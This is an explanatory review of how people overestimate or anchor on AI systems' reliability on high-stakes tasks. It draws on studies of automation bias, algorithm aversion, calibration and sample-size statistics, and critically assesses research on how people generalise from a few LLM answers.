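# Overconfidence and anchoring in human judgements of AI systems on high-stakes tasks

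## The basic ideas of trust, calibration, anchoring and high stakes

People who use an AI system decide which tasks to give it and how closely to check its work based on how often they think it will be right. Their estimate can be too high or too low. Overconfidence in an AI system means believing that it will succeed more often than it does. Much of what researchers know about this overconfidence comes from older work on how people estimate uncertain quantities and on how pilots and plant operators use automation.

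Suppose a clinician has asked a chatbot twenty routine questions and received good answers to all of them. The chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and can answer questions and carry out instructions in ordinary language. She now has a patient on two drugs and is considering asking the chatbot whether they interact. Her belief about the system might be that its answer has a 95% chance of being right. She also has some degree of trust in it, which Lee and See define in *Trust in automation* as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal under uncertainty and vulnerability. She may or may not rely on it, meaning act on its output, for instance by prescribing without checking the hospital's drug reference.

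### Belief, trust and reliance

In Lee and See's account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an aid but lack the time to switch it on. Presumably the reverse happens too, as when a clinician relies on a chatbot she hardly trusts because the pharmacist has gone home. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system improved people's sense of its reliability but hardly changed their willingness to take its advice.

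Beliefs, attitudes and reliance need different measures. To measure a belief, researchers ask for a number they can check against the record. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people forecast how well business students would do, and asked them what percentage of the time a statistical model would land within 5 percentiles of a student's true score. To measure an attitude, researchers ask for a rating, which in this study was confidence in the model's estimates from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot). To measure reliance, they watch what people do. These participants had to stake a cash bonus on either the model's forecasts or a human's, and most of those who were equally confident in the two bet on the human. A survey that finds high trust in a chatbot is therefore weak evidence that people act on its answers.

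When an AI system's output is a number, people can rely on it partially. The weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice, from 0 (no change) to 1 (adopting the advice fully). Someone who first guesses 140, is then advised 160 and settles on 150 has a weight of advice of 0.5.

Overreliance is acting on an output when it is wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, also treat it as a behaviour, separate from what people feel. The definition suits experimenters, who know the right answers, but it is a bit harsh on users. A clinician who follows a system that is right 999 times in 1,000 has overrelied on the occasion when it is wrong, but may still have had a sensible policy. Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the word for a different reason, which is that it suggests a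 cause. People miss things with computer aids for several reasons, and the favoured remedies of training and new procedures do not address all of them.

### Calibration, and whose confidence is too high

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If someone is well calibrated, nine in ten of the answers they rate as 90% likely to be right are right. Suppose the clinician gives 90% to each of 100 chatbot answers, and 90 turn out to be right. Overall she is perfectly calibrated. But if 80 of the questions were routine, with 78 right answers, and 20 were about drug interactions, with 12 right answers, then her 90% is slightly low for the routine questions (97.5%) and 30 points too high for the interactions (60%). The overall average hides this large error in the category that matters most. Lee and See would say that her trust lacks functional specificity,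 since she trusts the system equally on both kinds of question.

The way a researcher asks the question also affects the result. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) asked one group to name values for 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, so that the true figure had only a 10% chance of lying beyond them. It lay beyond them 24% of the time. A second group saw the first group's typical values and gave odds instead. Events to which they assigned a 34% chance on average happened 26% of the time. The first group was therefore overconfident and the second too cautious about the same quantities. Researchers who report how much users overestimate an AI system should say how they asked the question.

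Users' overconfidence in themselves is different from overconfidence in the system, and it often discourages them from using the system at all. Tversky and Kahneman report that when people gave ranges that should have contained the true value 98% of the time, the value fell outside in about 30% of cases. In one study by Dietvorst and colleagues, some participants earned money for forecasts within 20 percentiles of the truth, an easier target than the others had. They were more confident in themselves than the others were (3.20 against 2.67 on the five-point scale) and about equally confident in the model, and fewer of them chose the model. Self-confidence could also do harm by encouraging too much use, for example if a clinician asks the chatbot everything because she is sure she would spot a bad answer.

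The system also states its own confidence, either as a percentage or through its wording. This stated confidence has its own calibration, which anyone with an answer key can check. Users may or may not take the stated confidence at face value. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that LLMs tend to produce fluent, assured text even when the content is made up, and that users mistake this polish for reliability. On their account, the system's overconfidence makes users overconfident in the system.

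### Anchoring

Anchoring means staying too close to an early value or impression when later evidence should move the judgement further. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known demonstration, the experimenter spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then gave their own estimate by adjusting from it. The number had no bearing on the question, but the median estimate was 25 in the group that started from 10 and 45 in the group that started from 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

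An anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among students who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few terms and did not adjust far enough from there.

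An AI system can create two different anchors. One is its answer to the question at hand, which resembles the number on the wheel. If the chatbot says the two drugs are safe together, the clinician starts from "safe" and adjusts. The other is her early impression of the system, which is closer to the unfinished product because she extrapolates from the first twenty answers she has seen. The answer can distort her judgement of one case, while the impression can distort how she treats every later answer, including whether she looks at it closely.

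The impression is also much harder to study than a number from a wheel. The number carries no information, so any influence it has is a mistake, but twenty good answers are evidence and should change her view. To show anchoring, an experimenter has to show that people give the early answers more weight than they deserve, for example by finding that the same good and bad answers lead to different beliefs when their order changes. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, manipulated the impression directly. Their 2,784 participants checked ten AI suggestions about company emissions, of which the first three were either all correct or all incorrect.

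A good start can mislead in ways other than anchoring. None of the clinician's twenty questions was about drug interactions, so she has to judge the chatbot's reliability on that topic from its answers on others. The human generalization function describes how people revise their belief about a system's answer to one question after seeing it answer another. Part of this function may be human projection, the assumption that what is hard or easy for people is hard or easy for an AI system. The clinician has also learned about the chatbot's errors only by using it. The description-experience gap is the finding that people give a rare event less weight when they learn of it by experience than when they are told its probability, and in twenty questions she may not have seen a rare error at all.

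People can also anchor on the success rate of a single step when they judge a long task. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running commands, over many steps, and its task may fail if any step fails. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment by Bar-Hillel in which most people preferred to bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red (a probability of 0.48) than on drawing one once from a bag that was half red (0.50). They anchored on the 90% and adjusted down too little. By the same arithmetic, an agent that has a 90% chance of getting each of seven independent steps right, and cannot repair mistakes, completes the task slightly less than half the time.

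### What makes a task high-stakes

A high-stakes task is one in which a wrong result does much more harm than a right result does good. A right answer to the drug question saves the clinician a few minutes with the reference, but if she acts on a wrong one, she may injure the patient. The cost ratio α is the weight given to avoiding a wrong result relative to gaining a right one. It sets the deployment threshold, α/(1+α), which is the probability of success above which using the system is worthwhile.

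The clinician should demand more reliability as the possible harm grows, until she requires near certainty. The difference between a chatbot that is right 90% of the time and one that is right 99% of the time hardly matters when it drafts an email that she will read anyway, but it may determine whether she should rely on it for the drug question. A modest overestimate of its reliability that does no damage on everyday tasks can therefore lead her to rely on it for the drug question when she shouldn't.

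The stakes depend on the task and how people have arranged it. The same drug question is much less dangerous if a pharmacist checks every prescription before it reaches the patient. *Trust Us*, a paper that compares the two most-cited definitions of trust, accounts for this in its model, where users form an intention to rely on a system by weighing their trust, as an attitude, against perceived risk. A user whose trust matches the system well can therefore still go wrong by underestimating the harm.

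### Errors in both directions

Long before chatbots, people trusted some automation too much and some too little. Lee and See mention the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who did not intervene while a faulty navigation system let the ship drift off course for 24 hours and run aground. They also mention paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking other available information. The term comes from aviation research in the 1990s and appears in the subtitle of *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996). In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied it in airline-style "glass cockpits", which are built around electronic displays, with pilots who knew them. They distinguished omission errors, where a person misses a problem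 because the aid did not flag it, from commission errors, where a person follows the aid into a wrong action.

The standard laboratory result comes from *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999). According to Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers flew a basic simulator, half of them with an automated aid. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and the students without it did better. *Automation*, a similar comparison on identical events, traces the omission errors to the presence of the aid and rules out general complacency. It also found that the aid modestly improved performance on events where the aid did not err. Judging an aid by its average effect can therefore be misleading, since the help and the harm fall on different cases.

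Algorithm aversion is avoiding an algorithm after seeing it err. Dietvorst and colleagues named it based on five studies. In the first, 361 people played admissions officers. Some saw fifteen forecasts made by a statistical model, by themselves or by both, with the true result after each; a control group saw none. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus for ten new applicants. People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, although it was the better forecaster in all five studies. In the groups that saw both, 83% had seen the model outperform the human, yet these groups were still among the least likely to choose it. Seeing the model's errors lowered confidence in the model in all four studies that tested this, while seeing the human's larger errors lowered confidence in the human in only one.

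Algorithm appreciation is preferring an algorithm's advice to a person's. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then gave them all the same advice, 163 pounds, and let them revise. On average, people moved 45% of the way toward the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from other people. This preference was not itself an error, because the advice was only one pound off and even the algorithm group would have been more accurate if they had moved further. The preference weakened when people chose between the algorithm and their own estimate. Professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which reduced their accuracy, a finding relevant to clinicians who use AI.

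Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation conflict less than their names suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that people in Dietvorst's control groups, who had seen no forecasts, chose the model more often than the human, and that later papers wrongly cite the work as proof of a general dislike of algorithms. People seem fairly willing to use an algorithm until they see it make a mistake. In Dietvorst's experiments, people who saw the forecasts could not overlook a mistake, because the true answer appeared right after each one, but a clinician who gets a fluent wrong answer about two drugs may never find out that it was wrong.

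## What a run of good results can show in theory

We can call users overconfident only if we know how confident a careful person would be on the same evidence. Suppose the clinician checks each of the chatbot's twenty answers against a reliable source, and all twenty are right. She still has to work out how reliable the chatbot must be for her purpose, and how reliable she can conclude it is from twenty right answers.

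### The deployment threshold

Let a right answer be worth 1, a wrong answer −α (where α is the cost ratio), and not using the chatbot 0. If the chatbot is right with probability p, using it is worth p − α(1 − p) on average. This is positive when p is greater than α/(1 + α), the deployment threshold. The threshold is 50% when α = 1 and 99% when α = 99.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, derive the same threshold from a rule for scoring people's beliefs about LLMs. A person who believes with probability b that a model will answer correctly scores b if it does and α(1 − b) if it doesn't. Full belief (b = 1) scores p on average, full disbelief (b = 0) scores α(1 − p), and the two are equal at p = α/(1 + α). This version gives a reward for avoiding a wrong answer instead of a penalty for acting on one, but the difference in average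 payoff between using and not using the model is the same as in the first version.

The clinician can make α more concrete by expressing it in time. If a right answer saves her five minutes, α = 99 means a wrong answer does as much harm as losing 495 minutes, or a little over eight hours. Injuring a patient is surely worse than losing a working day, so her threshold for the drug question is above 99%.

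This derivation assumes that nothing goes wrong if she doesn't use the chatbot. If her usual method also gives a wrong answer 1% of the time, with the same consequences, the threshold at α = 99 falls from 99% to about 98%. Assuming a flawless alternative therefore sets the threshold too high, though only slightly in this example.

### Counting successes

If a system fails at a rate f, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. A chatbot that is wrong 14% of the time would answer twenty questions without an error about 5% of the time. By the usual convention, an observer can reject a failure rate with 95% confidence if it would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time, so twenty successes do not rule out failure rates up to about 14%.

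The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. Setting (1 − f)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small f, ln(1 − f) is roughly −f, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. For twenty trials the shortcut gives 15%, slightly above the exact figure. Working backwards from the deployment threshold gives the number of clean trials that the clinician would need:

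| Cost ratio α | Deployment threshold | Clean trials needed (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5 |
| 9 | 90% | 29 |
| 19 | 95% | 59 |
| 99 | 99% | 299 |
| 999 | 99.9% | 2,995 |

At the higher thresholds, she needs about three trials without a failure for every unit of α. If she asks ten drug-interaction questions a week and checks every answer, 299 trials take about seven months and 2,995 take nearly six years. These figures assume a perfect record, and one failure raises the requirement for 99% reliability from 299 trials to 473.

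A system with twenty successes in twenty trials is probably much more reliable than the 86% implied by the upper bound. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the probability that the next trial will succeed as (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s successes in n trials. This gives 21/22, or about 95%, after twenty successes in twenty trials, and 99% after 98 in 98. The rule assumes that every failure rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely at the outset, which is implausible for a commercial chatbot. Good published test results on similar questions would justify a higher starting estimate, and a known weakness would justify a lower one.

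By this standard, a clinician who has seen twenty good answers is not overconfident if she is 95% sure that the next routine answer will be good. To justify being 99.9% sure, she needs evidence besides those twenty answers. The number of trials to require before a particular deployment is a separate decision that also depends on what the trials cost.

### What breaks the count

These figures assume that the trials are independent, that they are a random sample of the tasks to come, and that the observer notices every failure. If the clinician catches only half of the chatbot's errors, twenty answers that look correct are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28%.

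People usually try a new system on easy tasks, which is sensible but makes the sample unrepresentative. A random sample only partly solves the problem, because it bounds the failure rate across all tasks combined, and the rate for one kind of task may be higher. Suppose 5% of the clinician's questions are about drug interactions and the chatbot has correctly answered 300 questions from her usual mix. She can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1% of her questions overall. But only about 15 of the 300 concerned interactions, so the bound for those is about 18%.

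It is also hard to know which tasks count as the same kind. Vafa and colleagues give examples from Llama-2 (70B), which Meta released in 2023. The model tracked which footballer was playing where after a series of swaps, then failed on an almost identical problem. It also calculated an economic quantity correctly but got a basic arithmetic expression wrong. Newer models may well answer all of these questions, but an observer still can't assume that two questions are equally hard for a model just because they look alike. Experiments have to establish how people actually extend a success from one question to another (the human generalization function).

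Failures can also be correlated. Suppose the clinician asks 300 questions in 30 sittings of ten, and the chatbot's errors come in batches because it sometimes misreads the patient's notes at the start. She then has something like 30 independent trials, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 10% rather than the 1% she might have calculated. For a similar reason, pooling records across a hospital helps less than the number of users suggests. If the chatbot is wrong about one pair of drugs, it will probably give every clinician the same wrong answer, and the records of the hundreds who never asked about that pair won't show the error.

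The system itself may also change. Suppose the provider replaces the model after the clinician has collected 299 clean trials, and she has seen twenty good answers since. She can still claim 99% reliability if she assumes that the new model is at least as good as the old one on her questions. Without that assumption, she has only twenty trials of the new model, and the upper bound on its error rate is 14% again. An update that improves the average may still introduce new errors on a few questions, so a better benchmark score is not enough to justify that assumption.

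### Why experience hides rare failures

Suppose the chatbot fails 1% of the time and 1,000 clinicians each use it 50 times. About 605 of them see no failures (0.99⁵⁰ = 0.605). About 306 see exactly one, which makes the failure rate look like 2%, and the other 89 see two or more. If each clinician used their own observed failure rate as their estimate, the estimates would average 1%, the true rate, but most clinicians would believe that the chatbot never fails.

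The 605 clinicians who have seen no errors go wrong only in reading too much into a small sample, since 50 successes are compatible with a failure rate of almost 6%. If seeing an error puts people off, as it did in Dietvorst's experiments, these clinicians are also more likely than the others to keep using the chatbot. A hospital that asks its current users how the chatbot is doing will then hear mostly from people who have never seen it make an error.

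People who quit early stay pessimistic for longer because they have stopped collecting evidence. Those who continue have a chance of finding out about the 1%, though where α is 99 or more, they may find out through a large loss.

### The description-experience gap

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, studied how people choose when they learn about a rare event in this way. They gave 100 students at the Technion in Haifa choices between two options with different payoffs. Half read the payoffs and their probabilities. The other half saw two buttons that each produced a random payoff when clicked, and they could click as often as they liked before making one choice for real money.

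The problem that most resembles using an AI system offered a choice between a sure loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. Of the students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned by clicking. Across all six problems, the groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction expected if people give rare events less weight when they learn about them from experience.

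Small samples explain a lot of this. The median student clicked 15 times per problem across both buttons. On average, 78% of the students saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. In the problem with the 32-point loss, all 12 students who saw the loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected. Recent draws also seemed to matter more than earlier ones. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half. A rare event has usually not happened recently, so giving recent draws more weight would lead people to neglect it even after a large sample.

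Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, argue that the small samples explain almost everything. They separate whether a person sees too few rare events, whether she misjudges how many she saw, and how much weight she gives that judgement when she chooses. They reanalysed the original data and repeated the experiment with 46 students, whom they also asked to estimate the probabilities. The estimates closely followed what the students had seen, with a median correlation of 0.97. Prospect theory, which holds that people overweight low probabilities, correctly predicted 63% of choices when Fox and Hadar used these estimates, but only 40% when they used the true probabilities, which the students had no way of knowing. On this account, the students chose sensibly enough given their draws and would have chosen differently with more draws, although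 a 63% success rate leaves a good deal unexplained.

Besides learning the odds in different ways, the two groups of students had different information. Someone who reads that the probability is 10% knows the probability, while someone who sees one loss in ten draws can only estimate it. *Sample decisions with description and experience* (Klingebiel and Zhu, 2023) treats this as a separate cause of the gap, because a sample gives people less reason to be confident that one option is better.

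Later work suggests there is some genuine underweighting as well. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, had people choose 100 times between a payoff of 0 and a gamble that won 1 point with 90% probability and lost 10 otherwise. After each choice they saw the result of both options, so they would have seen about ten losses however they chose. The gamble loses a tenth of a point on average, yet people took it 71% of the time. A liking for gambling alone doesn't explain this, because when Horowitz and Plonsky reversed the signs, so that the gamble usually lost 1 point but occasionally won 10, people chose it only 28% of the time, although it was now the better option.

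People in this experiment did react to a loss. After taking the gamble and losing 10 points, they took it again 67% of the time, compared with 78% after a win. Oddly, they were most willing to take it on the third trial after a loss. The gamble was only slightly worse than the safe option, so choosing it lost them very few points on average and they had little reason to be careful. A rare loss might affect people more if it were enormous. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, an experiment that varied how rare and how extreme outcomes were, found that people underweighted a rare outcome less when it was also extreme.

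Most work with an AI system is closer to what *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* calls partial feedback, a set-up between free clicking and full feedback in which every draw counts and people have to learn while earning. The clinician is in roughly this position, except that she may not learn the result even when she follows the advice. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) suggests that experiencing rare failures does not necessarily make people more cautious either, since respondents rated failures of AI agents as less severe if they had experienced them.

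### How a first impression colours later evidence

So far the clinician may have seen too few failures or given them too little weight, but she has recognised each one she saw. *First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) models a person who does not always recognise such failures. This person is trying to decide which of two hypotheses is true and starts with no preference. For the clinician, the hypotheses could be that the chatbot is sound on drug questions and that it is unsound.

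Each answer gives her a signal that points to the truth with probability θ, which is more than one half. If she leans towards "sound" and receives an unfavourable signal, she misreads it as favourable with probability q. If she leans towards "unsound", she misreads a favourable signal as unfavourable with the same probability. She never misreads a signal that agrees with her current view, or one that arrives while she is undecided. Otherwise she updates her beliefs perfectly, without knowing that she misreads any signals.

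With θ = 0.7 and q = 0.5, she is 93% sure that the chatbot is sound after three answers that look favourable to her. An outside observer who knew about her bias, and knew only how she had read the answers, would be 80% sure, because her second and third readings may be mistakes. If the next two answers look unfavourable to her, she has three readings against two and is still 70% sure, but the observer would be only 42% sure, so she believes a hypothesis that is more likely false than true. The observer's figure is lower because the two unfavourable readings must be correct, since she made them despite her bias, while two of the favourable ones remain doubtful.

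The order of the readings matters a great deal. If the two unfavourable readings had come before the three favourable ones, her tally would have been the same and she would again be 70% sure, but the observer would be 81% sure.

More evidence won't necessarily correct her. If the chatbot is unsound but she leans towards "sound", the next answer looks favourable to her with probability (1 − θ) + θq, which is 0.65 in this example, so her false belief tends to get stronger. Rabin and Schrag show that if the bias is strong enough, a person may end up almost certain of the wrong hypothesis even with an infinite amount of information. In the model this can happen when q is greater than 1 − 1/(2θ), which here means misreading more than 29% of unfavourable signals.

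The model applies only where evidence can be misread, such as a plausible paragraph about an unfamiliar drug. There was little to misread in Dietvorst's experiments. The results of an experiment on financial advice by Agnew, Bateman and colleagues support similar models, in which people use unclear signals to confirm what they already believe.

There is also evidence from professionals, although not about AI. In *First Impression Bias*, Hirshleifer, Lourie and colleagues (2021) found that if a company did especially well in the year before an equity analyst began to follow it, the analyst's later earnings forecasts were optimistic. A bad year led to pessimistic forecasts, and this effect was larger and lasted longer. Rabin and Schrag's model treats good and bad impressions alike, so it doesn't predict this difference. If the difference carries over to AI systems, an early failure would distort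 people's judgement more than an early success. Beck and colleagues manipulated the first three AI suggestions because they thought first impressions resist new information, and they cite Rabin and Schrag among their reasons for thinking so.

### High accuracy and the single case

Even a long and carefully checked record can mislead a clinician about an individual result. For example, a screening tool might flag 90% of the people who have a disease (its sensitivity) and clear 90% of those who don't (its specificity), so that 90% of its results are right overall. If 1% of people have the disease, then out of 1,000 people the tool flags 9 of the 10 who are ill and 99 of the 990 who are healthy. About 8% of its alarms (9 of 108) are correct, compared with 891 of its 892 all-clears.

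A doctor who has seen the tool give the right result nine times out of ten has a good estimate of its accuracy, but she would be badly wrong to assume that nine in ten of its alarms are true. At a prevalence of 1%, the tool would have to clear 99.9% of healthy people for that to be so. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to tools that look for anything rare, because a tool that cleared everybody would be right 99% of the time while missing every case.

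Base-rate neglect is the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is when judging a particular case. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of breast screening with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, about 7% of those who test positive have it, but physicians often give the sensitivity instead. AI systems can have a related flaw caused by class imbalance, when their training data contain too many examples of one category and too few of another. A system trained on such data tends to give the overrepresented answer too often.

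Von Felten and colleagues trained two models to tell the common cold, influenza and dengue apart from synthetic lists of symptoms. One was trained on equal numbers of each disease, and the other on almost nine times as many dengue cases as cold and influenza cases combined. The unbalanced model was right on 95.0% of its training cases, compared with 82.8% for the balanced model, so anyone judging by those results would have picked the unbalanced one. On new cases, however, it was right only 73.2% of the time, compared with 81.9% for the balanced model.

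The 46 participants, mostly without medical expertise, diagnosed 60 fictitious patients with each model's help. They knew from the instructions that colds were extremely common and dengue was very rare in Europe. For each patient they made a guess, saw the model's advice and could then change their answer. When their guess was wrong and the model was right, they switched to its answer 55% of the time on average with the balanced model and 12% with the unbalanced one. When their guess was right and the model was wrong, they kept their guess 58% of the time with the balanced model and 75% with the unbalanced one, as one would expect if they mostly ignored the unbalanced model.

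But the unbalanced model still influenced them. Its advice doubled the odds that they would answer dengue rather than a cold, compared with the balanced model's advice. Over the trials, they also became more likely to guess dengue before seeing any advice. So they underused a model they seem to have recognised as biased, while gradually picking up its bias.

The evidence for this second effect is weaker than for the first. von Felten and colleagues changed the analysis after registering their plan, so they treat the result as exploratory, and they accept that anchoring could explain part of it. The cases also didn't match the frequencies in the instructions, since even the balanced set contained the three diseases in equal numbers. A participant who guessed dengue more often was departing from those frequencies but not necessarily giving worse answers. Each model's advice was right in exactly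 half of the cases shown, so we can't learn from this experiment how people treat a biased system that is right nearly all the time.

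## Experiments on generalising from a few answers

Since 2024, several groups of researchers, many of them economists, have measured how people judge an LLM on new questions after seeing a few of its answers.

### When people choose the questions

Developers usually test a model on a fixed list of questions. A model that correctly answers every question another model does, and more, will do at least as well on any such list. But Vafa and colleagues point out that users choose their own questions, and may choose different ones for different models. In their framework, a model's performance in use is the sum of h(x|f) × t(x, f(x)) over all questions x. Here h(x|f) is the share of a person's use of model f that goes to question x, and t is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Switching to a better model raises t for some questions, but it may also change h.

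In their example, two models can both do all arithmetic. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus but can't do single-variable calculus, which people normally learn first. Someone who tries the first model may correctly conclude that it is only good for arithmetic, but someone who sees the second solve a multivariable problem may conclude that it can do any mathematics, and give it all three kinds of question.

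Suppose each person has 100 questions of each kind. The first model gets 100 arithmetic questions and answers them all correctly. The second gets all 300 questions and answers 200 correctly, so its accuracy in use is 67%. If a right answer is again worth 1 and a wrong answer −α, the first model is worth 100 to its user and the second is worth 200 − 100α. So the second model is worse in use whenever α is greater than 1, even though it can do everything the first can.

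Vafa and colleagues also prove that such a reversal is possible for any pair of models where one dominates the other in this way, provided that the better model makes at least one mistake and the weaker one gets at least one question right. The proof relies on a hypothetical person who uses the better model only on a question it gets wrong, and the weaker one only on a question it gets right. Real people presumably don't choose this badly, so how often the reversal happens depends on how they generalise.

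### The survey

Vafa and colleagues took 16,347 questions from two collections used to test LLMs. One covers 57 school, university and professional subjects, and the other supplied 22 tasks designed to be hard for LLMs. For each of 15 pairs of questions, respondents estimated the chance that an LLM would answer one correctly, saw how an LLM had answered the other, and then estimated the chance again. The survey didn't name a particular LLM.

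People did not change their estimate for most randomly chosen pairs of questions. This is sensible when the questions have little in common, like one about a television sitcom and one about arithmetic, but it makes random pairs an inefficient way to study generalisation. The researchers therefore ran the survey in seven stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates. They drew most of the next stage's pairs from the tenth that BERT rated most likely to do so. Including a final round for testing, they collected 18,972 judgements across 79 tasks.

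The final round contained 492 pairs, each judged by at least eight people. BERT predicted whether the majority would change their estimate with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.81. The AUC is the probability that the predictor gives a randomly chosen pair that changed people's beliefs a higher score than a randomly chosen pair that didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A predictor that used only whether the LLM had answered the earlier question correctly reached 0.60, and one that also used whether both questions came from the same task reached 0.69. The wording of the questions clearly improves the predictions, which suggests that people generalise in fairly similar ways.

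For 10,000 random pairs of questions, BERT predicted that people would change their belief 46% of the time on average after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. If an LLM correctly answers a basic question about colour, people are unlikely to change their minds about whether it can answer a complex chemistry question, but more likely to do so if it gets the basic question wrong. One respondent explained a change of mind by writing "The LLM had a problem with an easy question". This suggests that a run of correct answers to easy questions would do little to convince people that a system can handle hard tasks.

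### Whether better models do worse when mistakes are costly

The best-known claim from this work is that people get worse results from larger models than from smaller ones when mistakes are serious. To test it, Vafa and colleagues applied the scoring rule from which they derive the deployment threshold. They averaged the scores over pairs of questions and divided by the highest possible score, giving a result between 0 and 1, where higher is better. The table shows the results for six of their eight models, with sizes in billions of parameters where reported.

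| Deployment threshold | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (7B) | Llama-2 (13B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.494 | 0.499 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.396 | 0.395 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.390 | 0.388 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.388 | 0.386 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 has the best score at a threshold of 50% and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can induce false confidence. In MIT's news article about the work, *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024), Ashesh Rambachan, one of the paper's three authors, says that models that are getting better "can almost trick people" into expecting success on related questions.

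One reason to be cautious about this conclusion is that the gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca at 99% is only 0.013, on a sample of 500 pairs and without standard errors. The scores do fall fairly steadily as the models get bigger, including within the Llama-2 family, so the pattern may well be more than chance. But the pattern also depends on the scoring rule. Vafa and colleagues also tried cross-entropy, which penalises confident errors more heavily. It too ranks GPT-4 last at 99%, but it ranks GPT-4 first at 95%, where the original rule ranks Alpaca first.

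The beliefs in the table are also estimates, because Vafa and colleagues did not ask anyone in the survey what they thought of GPT-4. They used BERT to predict whether a person would change their mind, then filled in the new belief from the averages they had observed after right and wrong answers.

The biggest problem is that when α is large, the score mostly measures how much people disbelieve the model when it is wrong. A belief b scores b on a right answer and α(1 − b) on a wrong one, so as α grows, the wrong answers dominate both the score and the maximum it is divided by. The normalised score then tends towards the average of 1 − b over the wrong answers, regardless of how often the model is wrong. These conclusions follow from the formula, though Vafa and colleagues do not draw them.

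Suppose, for illustration, that a weak model gets 600 of 1,000 questions wrong and a strong one gets 200 wrong. At α = 99, the right answers carry less than 4% of the weight for either model, so we can treat the scores, 0.392 for the weak model and 0.379 for the strong one, as the average disbelief in wrong answers. If people accept answers in proportion to their beliefs, they accept about 61% of the weak model's wrong answers (365) and 62% of the strong model's (124). The strong model therefore does about a third of the harm, despite its lower score.

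The same pattern can appear even if people are perfectly calibrated. For example, one model might be right half the time and another 90% of the time, and a user might give every answer from the first a 50% chance of being right and every answer from the second a 90% chance. At α = 1, the first model scores 0.50 and the second 0.82. At α = 99, they score 0.50 and 0.17. The better model goes from first to last, as GPT-4 does in the table, even though the user has not overestimated either model's success rate. This happens because the user has more confidence in all of the better model's answers, including the wrong ones.

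The score also doesn't simulate a careful user, because someone who required 99% confidence would not act on an answer they gave a 62% chance of being right. To know whether people would use GPT-4 too much at that threshold, we would need to know how often they are at least 99% sure of an answer that turns out to be wrong, which we can't work out from an average.

The more modest claim that people are bad at telling which questions an LLM will get wrong does seem to hold up. Vafa and colleagues support it with a small survey on high school chemistry and logic puzzles, in which respondents judged both people and LLMs from one answer. People were more often right when respondents were more confident about them, but this relationship was less clear for LLMs. The survey measured beliefs directly, so it avoids most of the problems above, but the human answers came from only 15 people. MIT's article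 presents the comparison as one of the main findings, but the evidence is too weak for that.

### Judging a machine by what people find hard

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people generalise badly about AI because they apply the same mental model to machines as to other people. This "ability model" assumes that each person has a single level of ability in a field such as mathematics, and each task has a single level of difficulty. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Success on a hard task is especially strong evidence of high ability, and failure on an easy task is especially strong evidence of low ability.

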